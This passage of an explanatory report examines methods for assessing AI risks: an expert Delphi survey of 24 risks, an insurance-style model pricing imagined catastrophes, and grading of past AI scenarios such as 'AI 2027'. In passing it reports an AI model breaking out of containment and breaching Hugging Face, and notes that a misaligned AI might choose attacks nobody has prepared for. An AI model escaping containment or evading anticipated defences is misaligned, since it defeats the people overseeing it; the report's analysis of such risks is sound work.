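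The model also has to allow for repeated attempts. If a deceptive email fools one employee in 100 on average, an attacker who sends it to 100 employees has a 63% chance of fooling at least one. An expert asked for the chance of "gaining access" needs to know whether the question means one email or a whole campaign.

A simple chain also leaves out any damage after the last step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attacks can spread through connected systems. It discusses a proposal to combine FAIR, a method that expresses cyber risk as an expected loss in money, with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that lead to it. FAIR uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the range of each estimate. The paper concludes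 that robust numbers require a coherent scenario. In the bank story, for example, nobody can estimate how many customers would withdraw their money without knowing what the rumour says and how far it has spread.

### The MIT study of 272 experts

A Delphi study can cover many risks at once because the experts judge each risk as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare 24 AI risks, taken from an earlier review that combined 74 existing frameworks.

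| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
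| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures of AI systems | Misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones); dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from interacting AI systems |

The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The experts said which of the 24 risks they knew about and estimated the severity of only those, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm.

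In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw the others' ratings and reasons, without names, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and reading the reasons helps experts who have misunderstood a definition. But in at least some of the material, an AI-generated summary of the comments appeared above the full text, so a poor summary could have influenced many experts. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

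For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two cases. In "business as usual", organisations and governments would carry on as before, without further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they would make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

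The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, of which the table shows three.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
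| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven kinds of harm are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of rights and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied. A risk therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level for any one kind of harm, even if nobody died.

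### What the experts answered

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and at or above 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
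| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, was the other risk that stayed above 10% with mitigations. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from the trade site PPC Land. These two figures deserve some caution because the site lists fraud and scams as the experts' most frequent top concern, while the paper lists weapons and cyberattacks.

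The order of dangerous capabilities and power centralisation in the ranking could easily be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.1% to 24.8%). These intervals also cover only the uncertainty about which experts took part. If the whole profession were too pessimistic, surveying more experts would narrow the intervals without correcting the estimates.

The difference between the two columns is weak evidence that mitigation works. The experts answered for both cases in the same survey, and few people would say that sensible precautions make things worse. The experts may also have imagined very different policies. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigation short because they feared that a precise one, such as a share of national income, would steer the answers. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison noisier. A regulator who wants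 to know whether a specific law would help has to ask experts about that law.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

A simple way to test the separate estimates is to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks overlap completely, so that one event would count under all of them, it is only 10%. In the actual results it would be at least 21.5%, because the most likely catastrophe alone has that chance.

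The same calculation for pragmatic mitigations gives about a 71% chance that at least one of the 24 risks occurs, if all are independent and have a 5% chance each. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be about 12%, the highest single estimate.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about that probability and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Their list of risks supports this warning. An attack with a biological weapon designed by AI would count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are better described as reasons why other harms might occur than as separate harms.

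Because the risks overlap, their probabilities need not add up to near-certain disaster, but the overlap also makes the probabilities harder to use. A government that budgeted for each of the 18 risks separately could pay to prevent the same event several times. Asking the experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have shown how much overlap they had in mind. It would also have revealed inconsistent answers, such as 20% for one risk but 10% for any catastrophe.

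### What counted as a catastrophe

The definition of a catastrophe is so broad that two experts could give the same probability for entirely different events. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening civilisation, while a million deaths would be a far worse disaster.

Some experts also appear to have added up many small losses. One wrote that the cost of AI discrimination would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, which adds up to the $100 billion threshold over five years. Another, quoted by PPC Land, calculated the lost earnings of 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year. By that method, it would count as a catastrophe if two million people each lost a year's pay of $50,000. Those losses would be serious, but most readers would not picture them when they hear "catastrophe".

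News reports can easily lose this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", and gives the full definition further down. The experts' answers do not support that opening claim, because the 21.5% also includes futures in which AI causes huge financial losses and nobody dies.

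Saeri and colleagues reply that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common scale, and that they adapted the best one they could find. They tested it on six experts and raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after learning that some existing harms already exceed $10 billion a year. This left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They accept that the columns may not match. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%, and describe 10% as a point of reference, not an objective threshold.

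On the study's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is less cautious, stating that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. The paper supports this with American dam safety guidelines, but a dam engineer can say what would happen if the dam broke, while the study's 10% doesn't distinguish mass death from financial loss. If the harm is a million deaths, even a 1% chance over five years justifies strong measures, so the exact percentage hardly matters. If the harm is $100 billion of losses spread across the world economy, the benefits of AI could be larger, and the case for action depends on comparing the two. The study could have settled which case applies by asking for a separate probability of each harm.

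### Who was on the panel

People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend three rounds rating its dangers. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through a public form and professional networks. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Men made up 68% of the experts.

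Letting experts choose which risks to rate may have raised the estimates further. Someone who has spent ten years on cyberattacks probably knows more about them than other people do, but may also have chosen the field because it seemed frightening. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of selection, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because general forecasters would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to consult specialists about how a harm could happen. It is a weaker reason to rely on them for the probability. (How well experts and forecasters have predicted past events comes up later.)

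The team could have tested for this selection effect by also assigning each expert two or three random risks from outside their field. If outsiders had given much lower figures, the team would have known that the choice of panel mattered and could have reported both results.

Saeri and colleagues also defend their estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That means within a factor of ten, so a forecast of 1% would count as consistent with a panel's 10%. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but the team points out that these were for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the panel's estimates.

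The answers also date from late 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then. When Axios reported the results in July 2026, it mentioned that an OpenAI model had just broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Experts might have given different estimates for misalignment if they had known about that event. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey over time, which would at least show how much such events change expert opinion.

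### What an average hides

The published percentages are means, which can hide disagreement among the experts. If 45 out of 50 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0% and five put it at 50%, the mean is 5%, a figure none of them believes. The panel's experts disagreed sharply about the likelihood of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment. Distributing 100 points also makes it hard to give an answer as low as one in a million, which may have raised the lowest estimates.

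Saeri and colleagues describe their means as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. In the example, the median would be zero and would not reflect the five worried experts' answers. An assessor should therefore publish the mean, the median and the full spread of answers, then look at the reasons the outliers gave.

The study's other measure, mean severity, is harder to defend as a guide to priorities. The team scored the five levels from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores, which treats each step as equal although most steps multiply the financial loss by about 100. If one risk is certain to cause substantial harm and another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm, both score 3.0. But the first risk costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, 500 times as much.

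The study chose its "top five" risks by this measure, and their scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49. This is why false information made the list with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while environmental harm, with 17%, did not. A regulator mainly worried about catastrophes should instead rank the risks by the probability of the top level.

### Dark speculation

The MIT panel worked from a fixed list of 24 risks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to lengthen such a list and estimate the probability of each new item as it is added. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a new story moves an event from the third group to the second, so people can estimate its probability before it occurs.

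The procedure works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events into a single figure.
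5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes the next story.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 request for data, the government's insurance programme described a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta, specifying the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to calculate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. This shows that underwriters can estimate losses from a scenario even though no such attack has ever happened. But they could calculate those losses from the buildings and workers they insure, and they did not have to do the harder task of estimating how likely the attack was.

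A story that specifies the street corner and the hour helps an underwriter calculate the damage, but an attack at exactly that place and time has almost no chance of happening. A useful probability has to cover a whole class of similar events. If one underwriter considers radioactive bombs in Atlanta and another considers them in any American city, their estimates won't be comparable. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details are enough for judging the size and frequency of such an event. The agency could avoid much of this confusion by stating which class of events each story represents.

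### How the loss model works

To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues use a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. It treats catastrophes as arriving at random at a constant average rate, each with a loss of random size. The total loss by time *t* is

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

Here N(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by time *t*, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ per year, the expected total loss by time *t* is λ × *t* × the average loss. If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the assessor adds their expected totals.

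Suppose that underwriters have assessed three stories about AI, with these invented results.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Expected loss per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI service fails for a day | 1 in 50 | $1 billion | $0.02 billion | 3% |
| AI-written malware shuts down ports | 1 in 200 | $20 billion | $0.10 billion | 16% |
| An AI-assisted attack disables power grids | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $0.50 billion | 81% |
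| Total | | | $0.62 billion | 100% |

The rarest event accounts for about 81% of the expected loss, yet there is a 77% chance that none of the three events will occur in a decade, so an analyst who counted only past losses would usually find none. Even if the service failure had already happened and the analyst had estimated its rate correctly, their estimate of the expected loss would be $0.02 billion, about a thirtieth of the total.

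The total also depends mainly on the estimate that is hardest to check. The expected loss falls to $0.17 billion a year if the power grid attack is ten times rarer than the underwriters think, and rises to $5.12 billion if it is ten times more common. A tenfold error in the rate of service failures would leave the total between $0.60 billion and $0.80 billion. The underwriters should therefore spend most of their time on the rarest event, and the agency should publish the range as well as the single figure.

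Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the risk relative to the underwriters' own estimate, but nobody knows whether that estimate is right. Their model allows underwriters to misjudge losses but assumes that the errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrate vivid stories, each new story will inflate the total further. Counting two versions of the same attack as separate events would also inflate it. The claim that even biased speculation is better than none therefore holds only if the estimates are not too inflated.

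The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for AI. Carpenter and colleagues note that attacks may come in clusters after someone finds a new weakness, and that damage to power grids can spread to financial markets. They argue that others can adapt the model to account for these effects and that the case for speculation still holds. But clustering matters a great deal to an insurer, because paying for three disasters in one year is harder than paying for three over thirty years.

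The procedure also deliberately excludes harms that build up gradually. An AI tool that slowly weakens nurses' ability to write notes causes no sudden loss for an underwriter to price, so an assessor would have to track that harm in another way, such as through repeated surveys.

### Why writers and underwriters should be separate

Carpenter and colleagues assign the writing and the estimating to different groups. This guards against writers overestimating the likelihood of events they have imagined. An underwriter who didn't write the story can find it gripping and still judge that it will almost certainly never happen. Writers can also explore outlandish ideas without having to defend them as likely.

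Carpenter and colleagues are particularly concerned about "red line events", whose expected harm is so large that a regulator would ban or delay AI. If the writers exaggerate and the underwriters are sceptical, separating the two groups prevents a needless ban. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the procedure can cause a needless ban, and an analyst who had never heard the story would have made a better decision.

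The benefit of separation thus depends on the underwriters' skill. In analysing the sceptical case, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about an event's frequency shrink as the catastrophe gets larger. They give no evidence for this, and the opposite seems more likely, since underwriters have many past claims for burst pipes to learn from and none for AI-assisted attacks on a continent's power supply. Underwriters can also have a stake in the estimates. An insurer that sells cover against AI disasters may gain from high estimates, while one about to insure an AI company may prefer low ones.

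An agency could check for such bias by giving the same story to two groups of underwriters who do not communicate. It could also give some underwriters a bare summary of the event and others the full story. If those who read the full story give a higher probability for the same class of event, the detail is distorting their judgement. Completely separating underwriters from the author would have a drawback, though, because an underwriter may need to ask whether the attackers in a story have access to a laboratory. Written questions and answers that every underwriter can see would allow this without letting the author argue for a high probability.

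Publishing the stories helps companies and governments prepare. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent for an attack on the New York subway. Security agencies can use the story to see where they could intervene, such as by monitoring laboratories, but terrorists can read it too. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people have described and choose one that nobody has prepared for. They suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates or notice what the writers missed.

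## How past scenarios compare with what happened

The probabilities that panels and underwriters give to scenarios are hard to check in advance. But some older scenarios describe years that have now arrived, so they can be compared with what happened. This comparison requires care, because a reader who knows the outcome can find passages in almost any long story that seem to predict it.

### What a fair check needs

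Someone grading a past scenario needs a list of claims that was fixed before the outcome was known. Each claim needs a date, because a prediction like "AI will disrupt an election" can never be proven wrong without one.

The grader also needs a rule for counting partial hits. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which its writers grade in the following edition. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

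Neither percentage shows whether the forecasts were any good, because a list of safe bets would have scored higher. A grader therefore has to compare them with a simple forecast, such as "nothing will change". One measure of the difference is

skill = 1 − (error of the scenario / error of the simple forecast).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that does no better than the simple forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

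For example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score when the scenario was written was about 72%. The AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), reported an actual result of 74.5%. The prediction was off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5, so the prediction's skill was 1 − 10.5/2.5, or −3.2. One score over a few months is weak evidence about a whole scenario, but the prediction's error alone would not have shown that a forecast of no change was more accurate.

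### When an unfulfilled scenario is not an error

Suppose a hospital's staff read a scenario in which a faulty update cuts doctors off from their patients' records. The hospital starts keeping paper copies, the update does cut off the records, and no patients are harmed. A grader who looks only for injured patients will count the scenario as a false alarm, although it may have saved lives.

The grader can avoid this mistake by checking the steps as well as the ending: whether the update failed, whether the hospital acted because of the warning, and what happened at hospitals that did not prepare. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked, so defenders of a scenario should have to name the action that prevented the harm and show that it came after the warning.

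Explorative scenarios raise a different difficulty, because something that can happen may still never happen. A set of such scenarios often contains futures that exclude one another, so most of them have to fail. A set in which prices rise, fall and stay the same, on the other hand, cannot miss. It makes more sense to ask whether the set included the important events that did occur, in enough detail for somebody to prepare. (The stories from the 2024 chatbot study look five years ahead, so even this check would be premature.)

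### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

Shell's success is the best-known argument for scenario planning. In Wack's account, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, his team asked what the oil-producing countries wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production at a low price. The team concluded that the price was likely to jump by the mid-1970s. It also examined the future most managers expected, in which oil stayed cheap and plentiful, and argued that this would require several miracles at once.

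In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack's team at Shell had understood the pressure on the price but had not forecast the war or the embargo. Popular versions of the story nonetheless credit Shell with predicting the crisis itself.

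The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A set of scenarios that described both cheap and expensive oil, without giving probabilities, would have covered either outcome. The man who led the work wrote the standard account twelve years later. Companies whose scenarios failed also had little reason to publish articles about them.

### Deepfakes and the 2020 US election

In 2020 Diakopoulos, who later helped develop SSE, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson published eight scenarios about deepfakes (realistic AI-made video or audio of real people) in that year's US presidential election. They used the scenarios to identify harms to deceived voters, to the people depicted and to trust in elections, and then to compare remedies. The scenarios were explorative, so they contained no forecasts that could turn out wrong.

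No deepfake visibly affected the 2020 race. The misleading videos that spread widely were mostly real footage that somebody had cut, slowed down or mislabelled. Some US states and large platforms had restricted deceptive deepfakes before the article appeared. Those restrictions may have helped, but the scenarios could not have prompted them. The more likely reason deepfakes had no visible effect is that ordinary editing was easier and worked well enough.

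Events more like those in the stories came later. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Diakopoulos and Johnson had therefore described a real kind of harm about three years before it became prominent. That is useful in an explorative scenario, but readers who treated the stories as a forecast for 2020 would have prepared for the wrong kind of fake.

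The harm also seems to have been smaller than many people feared. The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. The effect of the other half on election results is unknown, because nobody can observe how the same elections would have gone without them.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

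In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing how AI would develop each year from 2022 to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He guessed what would most plausibly happen in the first year, treated that guess as true when writing the second, and continued this way through 2026. The essay is therefore a predictive scenario, so it is fair to score it against what happened.

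*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) independently grades the essay's first three years. The grader extracted 35 claims and scored each for correctness and difficulty.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The published totals for the two middle columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

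The share of correct claims fell as the essay looked further ahead. Every claim that the grader marked as wrong had at least a medium difficulty score. Some of the correct claims were very specific. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the grader counted among the most impressive predictions.

However, the grading took about an hour and rested mostly on intuition, and other readers judged some claims differently. Kokotajlo had written that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. The grader listed this among the best predictions, but *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) counts it as a miss because some companies did train bigger ones. Kokotajlo also predicted that enthusiasm for chatbots would fade in 2024, which the grader thought was wrong and a commenter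 thought was exactly right. Having another person grade the predictions without seeing the first scores would show how much the 54% depends on the grader.

In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay. He had foreseen that models would write "notes to self", now called chain of thought, before answering, and that developers would organise AI agents into "bureaucracies" whose members check one another's work. He had also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He correctly predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China but placed them in 2024, two years late.

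Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were mostly about the world outside the laboratory. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet, with American liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026. He says he "basically missed this", but that propaganda's effect might be larger than anyone realises, since people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. That is possible, but people would have noticed a divided internet, so that prediction was still wrong.

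Although some social claims were too dramatic, Kokotajlo underestimated chatbot use. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

The essay also became famous because its predictions came true. Other people made predictions about AI in 2021 that readers don't remember. Kokotajlo's next scenario is a better test of his skill, because it drew attention before anyone knew how it would turn out.

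### "AI 2027" in its first year

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They held about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and said their goal was predictive accuracy. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research until, during 2027, they surpass humans at nearly everything. It has two alternative endings, at most one of which can come true.

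The table shows some of the claims that have come due.

| Claim and date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents appear but struggle to gain wide use (mid-2025) | OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and few people used it | On time |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion (June 2025) | OpenAI reached this value by October 2025 | Up to four months late |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year (2025) | OpenAI reached a rate of about $20 billion | Slightly early |
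| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals (late 2025) | The authors estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
| The US Defense Department contracts directly with the leading company (late 2026) | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 | Over a year early |

AI Futures Project calculated that, by the end of 2025, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative claims were on schedule. The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category even though this gave a lower figure.

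They also had to decide which version of their forecast to grade. One measure of progress is the length of the programming tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. By this measure, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw only the graph, so a strict grader would use the lower figure.

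*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable than the authors' own assessment. It found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, which is hard to reconcile with the SWE-bench result.

If events move more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the forecast has not necessarily failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought a later date more likely than not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

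### Loose matches and missing misses

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. By April 2026 its author, who has no connection with the project, had classed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The headline figure of 51% combines the 27 predictions that are confirmed, ahead or on track. But those on track have not come true yet, and the tracker has no category for failed predictions. The author also writes that most of the capability predictions are running late, although only 4 of the 53 predictions are classed as behind.

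Graders can disagree about whether the same event came early or late. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that general improvements in coding and reasoning had enabled its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The tracker matches this with a model that *AI 2027* places in early 2027, which makes the event about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also quotes a passage set in late 2025, in which training in coding makes an earlier model a good hacker. By that passage, the event was several months late.

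FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original project and was more sceptical about its dates, admits that a story is hard to score. For example, in May 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the US government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both events, although the first is a company acting against its staff and the second is a government acting against a company. A grader who accepts this match would probably have accepted many other events too.

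### From behind schedule to ahead of it

Assessments of *AI 2027* also depended on when they were made. Kokotajlo and his coauthors moved their forecasts later during 2025. By January 2026, his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date up to mid-2028 because programming agents had improved faster than expected.

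In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation of the pace of progress at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

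On these figures, AI's own contribution makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, this puts the acceleration five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. This surprised them too, since in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

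This does not contradict the 65% from February, which averaged many quantities up to the end of 2025, while the new figure covers a single quantity at one company. The new figure is also less certain than "five months ahead" suggests. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and METR removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. If progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.1, AI would account for a factor of about 1.08, which is hardly noticeable.

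Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can take over AI research from humans to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%. The scenario's boldest claims, which begin with fully automated programming in March 2027, are still untested.

### Technical and social predictions

The evidence that scenarios can anticipate events is strongest for technical progress. Kokotajlo correctly described, up to five years in advance, several steps from text prediction to working agents, and *AI 2027* got the direction of most trends right even where it was wrong about their speed. Both scenarios come from the same small group of specialists, so their record shows that some experts can predict technical progress, but it doesn't show that writing scenarios makes people good at predicting it.

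A comparison with other forecasters also gives mixed results. Participants in a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, so they were too optimistic, as *AI 2027* was. *AI 2027* did better on revenue. Its forecast came within about 10% of OpenAI's actual revenue, whereas the survey's participants predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue.

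There is no comparable evidence that scenarios predict social effects well. The person who graded the 2021 essay had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its social ones, but this came from skimming the list, and they did not publish a count for each type. Kokotajlo's errors about propaganda and the absence of the deepfakes expected in 2020 both suggest that people overestimated how quickly AI would distort politics. Assessors should remember this when disinformation tops a list of harms, as it did in the European news stories.

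The tracker appears to show the opposite pattern, with capabilities arriving later than predicted and risks earlier, but its main example of an early risk, the ability to find security flaws, is itself a technical capability. The early dealings between AI companies and the Pentagon are better evidence of social foresight, though they are only a few events.

Many of the scenario's clearest social claims concern late 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that by then the stock market would have risen 30% during the year, the job market for junior software engineers would be in turmoil, and 10,000 people would have protested against AI in Washington. The gradings by the authors, the tracker and FutureSearch all came too early to judge these claims. The stock market and protest claims would be easy to check, but "turmoil" needs a definition, which the grader should choose before looking at the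 employment figures.

Social effects may be harder to predict than technical progress. A forecaster can extend a measured trend in computing power, but the effects of propaganda depend on how companies, parties and voters respond to it and to one another. Kokotajlo thinks he may have gone wrong by assuming that technology companies would continue to moderate political debate as they did in 2021. Several changed their approach for reasons that had little to do with AI.

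### Harms named in impact assessments

The most useful test for an assessor would compare the harms named in AI impact assessments with those that incident databases later recorded. No published study appears to have done this. The successes of expert forecasters do not show whether stories by laypeople, or the assessments built on them, identify the right harms.

Such a study would not be difficult to design. Researchers could collect dated assessments of products now in use and have two people independently match the harms listed in each assessment with those reported afterwards. Suppose an assessment listed 20 harms, of which five occurred, and the database recorded three unlisted ones. The assessors would have foreseen five of the eight recorded harms (63%), and 25% of the harms they listed would have occurred. The 25% matters less because the company may have prevented some of the other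 15 harms.

The researchers should then repeat the matching with a general list, such as the 24 risks in the MIT study. If that list also covered five of the eight harms in as much detail, the company could have learned as much from the list as from its own assessment.

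## Combining scenarios and surveys with other evidence

Besides scenarios and survey answers, an assessor can often obtain other evidence, such as records of tool use, test results and reports of past incidents. Each kind of evidence suits a different question.

| Evidence | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | What might happen? | They contain no probabilities. |
| Surveys and interviews | What do people notice? | People overlook some harms, and those who answer may be unusual. |
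| Usage logs | How often does something happen? | They record behaviour inside the product, not its causes or its effects elsewhere. |
| Trials | What causes what? | Most are short, and volunteers may differ from ordinary users. |
| Tests | What can the system do? | The conversations are artificial. |
| Incident records | What has already happened? | Nobody knows how many cases went unreported. |

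A trial here means an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a tool, or to no tool, and compare the outcomes.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a useful example because all six kinds of evidence are available on it. Roughly, people are emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they feel they need it and become distressed without it.

### Dependence in stories and in users' own accounts

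Dependence was a common worry in the chatbot scenario study, and specialists in the Futures Wheel study added the risk of children grieving for a discontinued AI toy. Assessors can use such stories to identify ways harm could occur, then look for them in other evidence.

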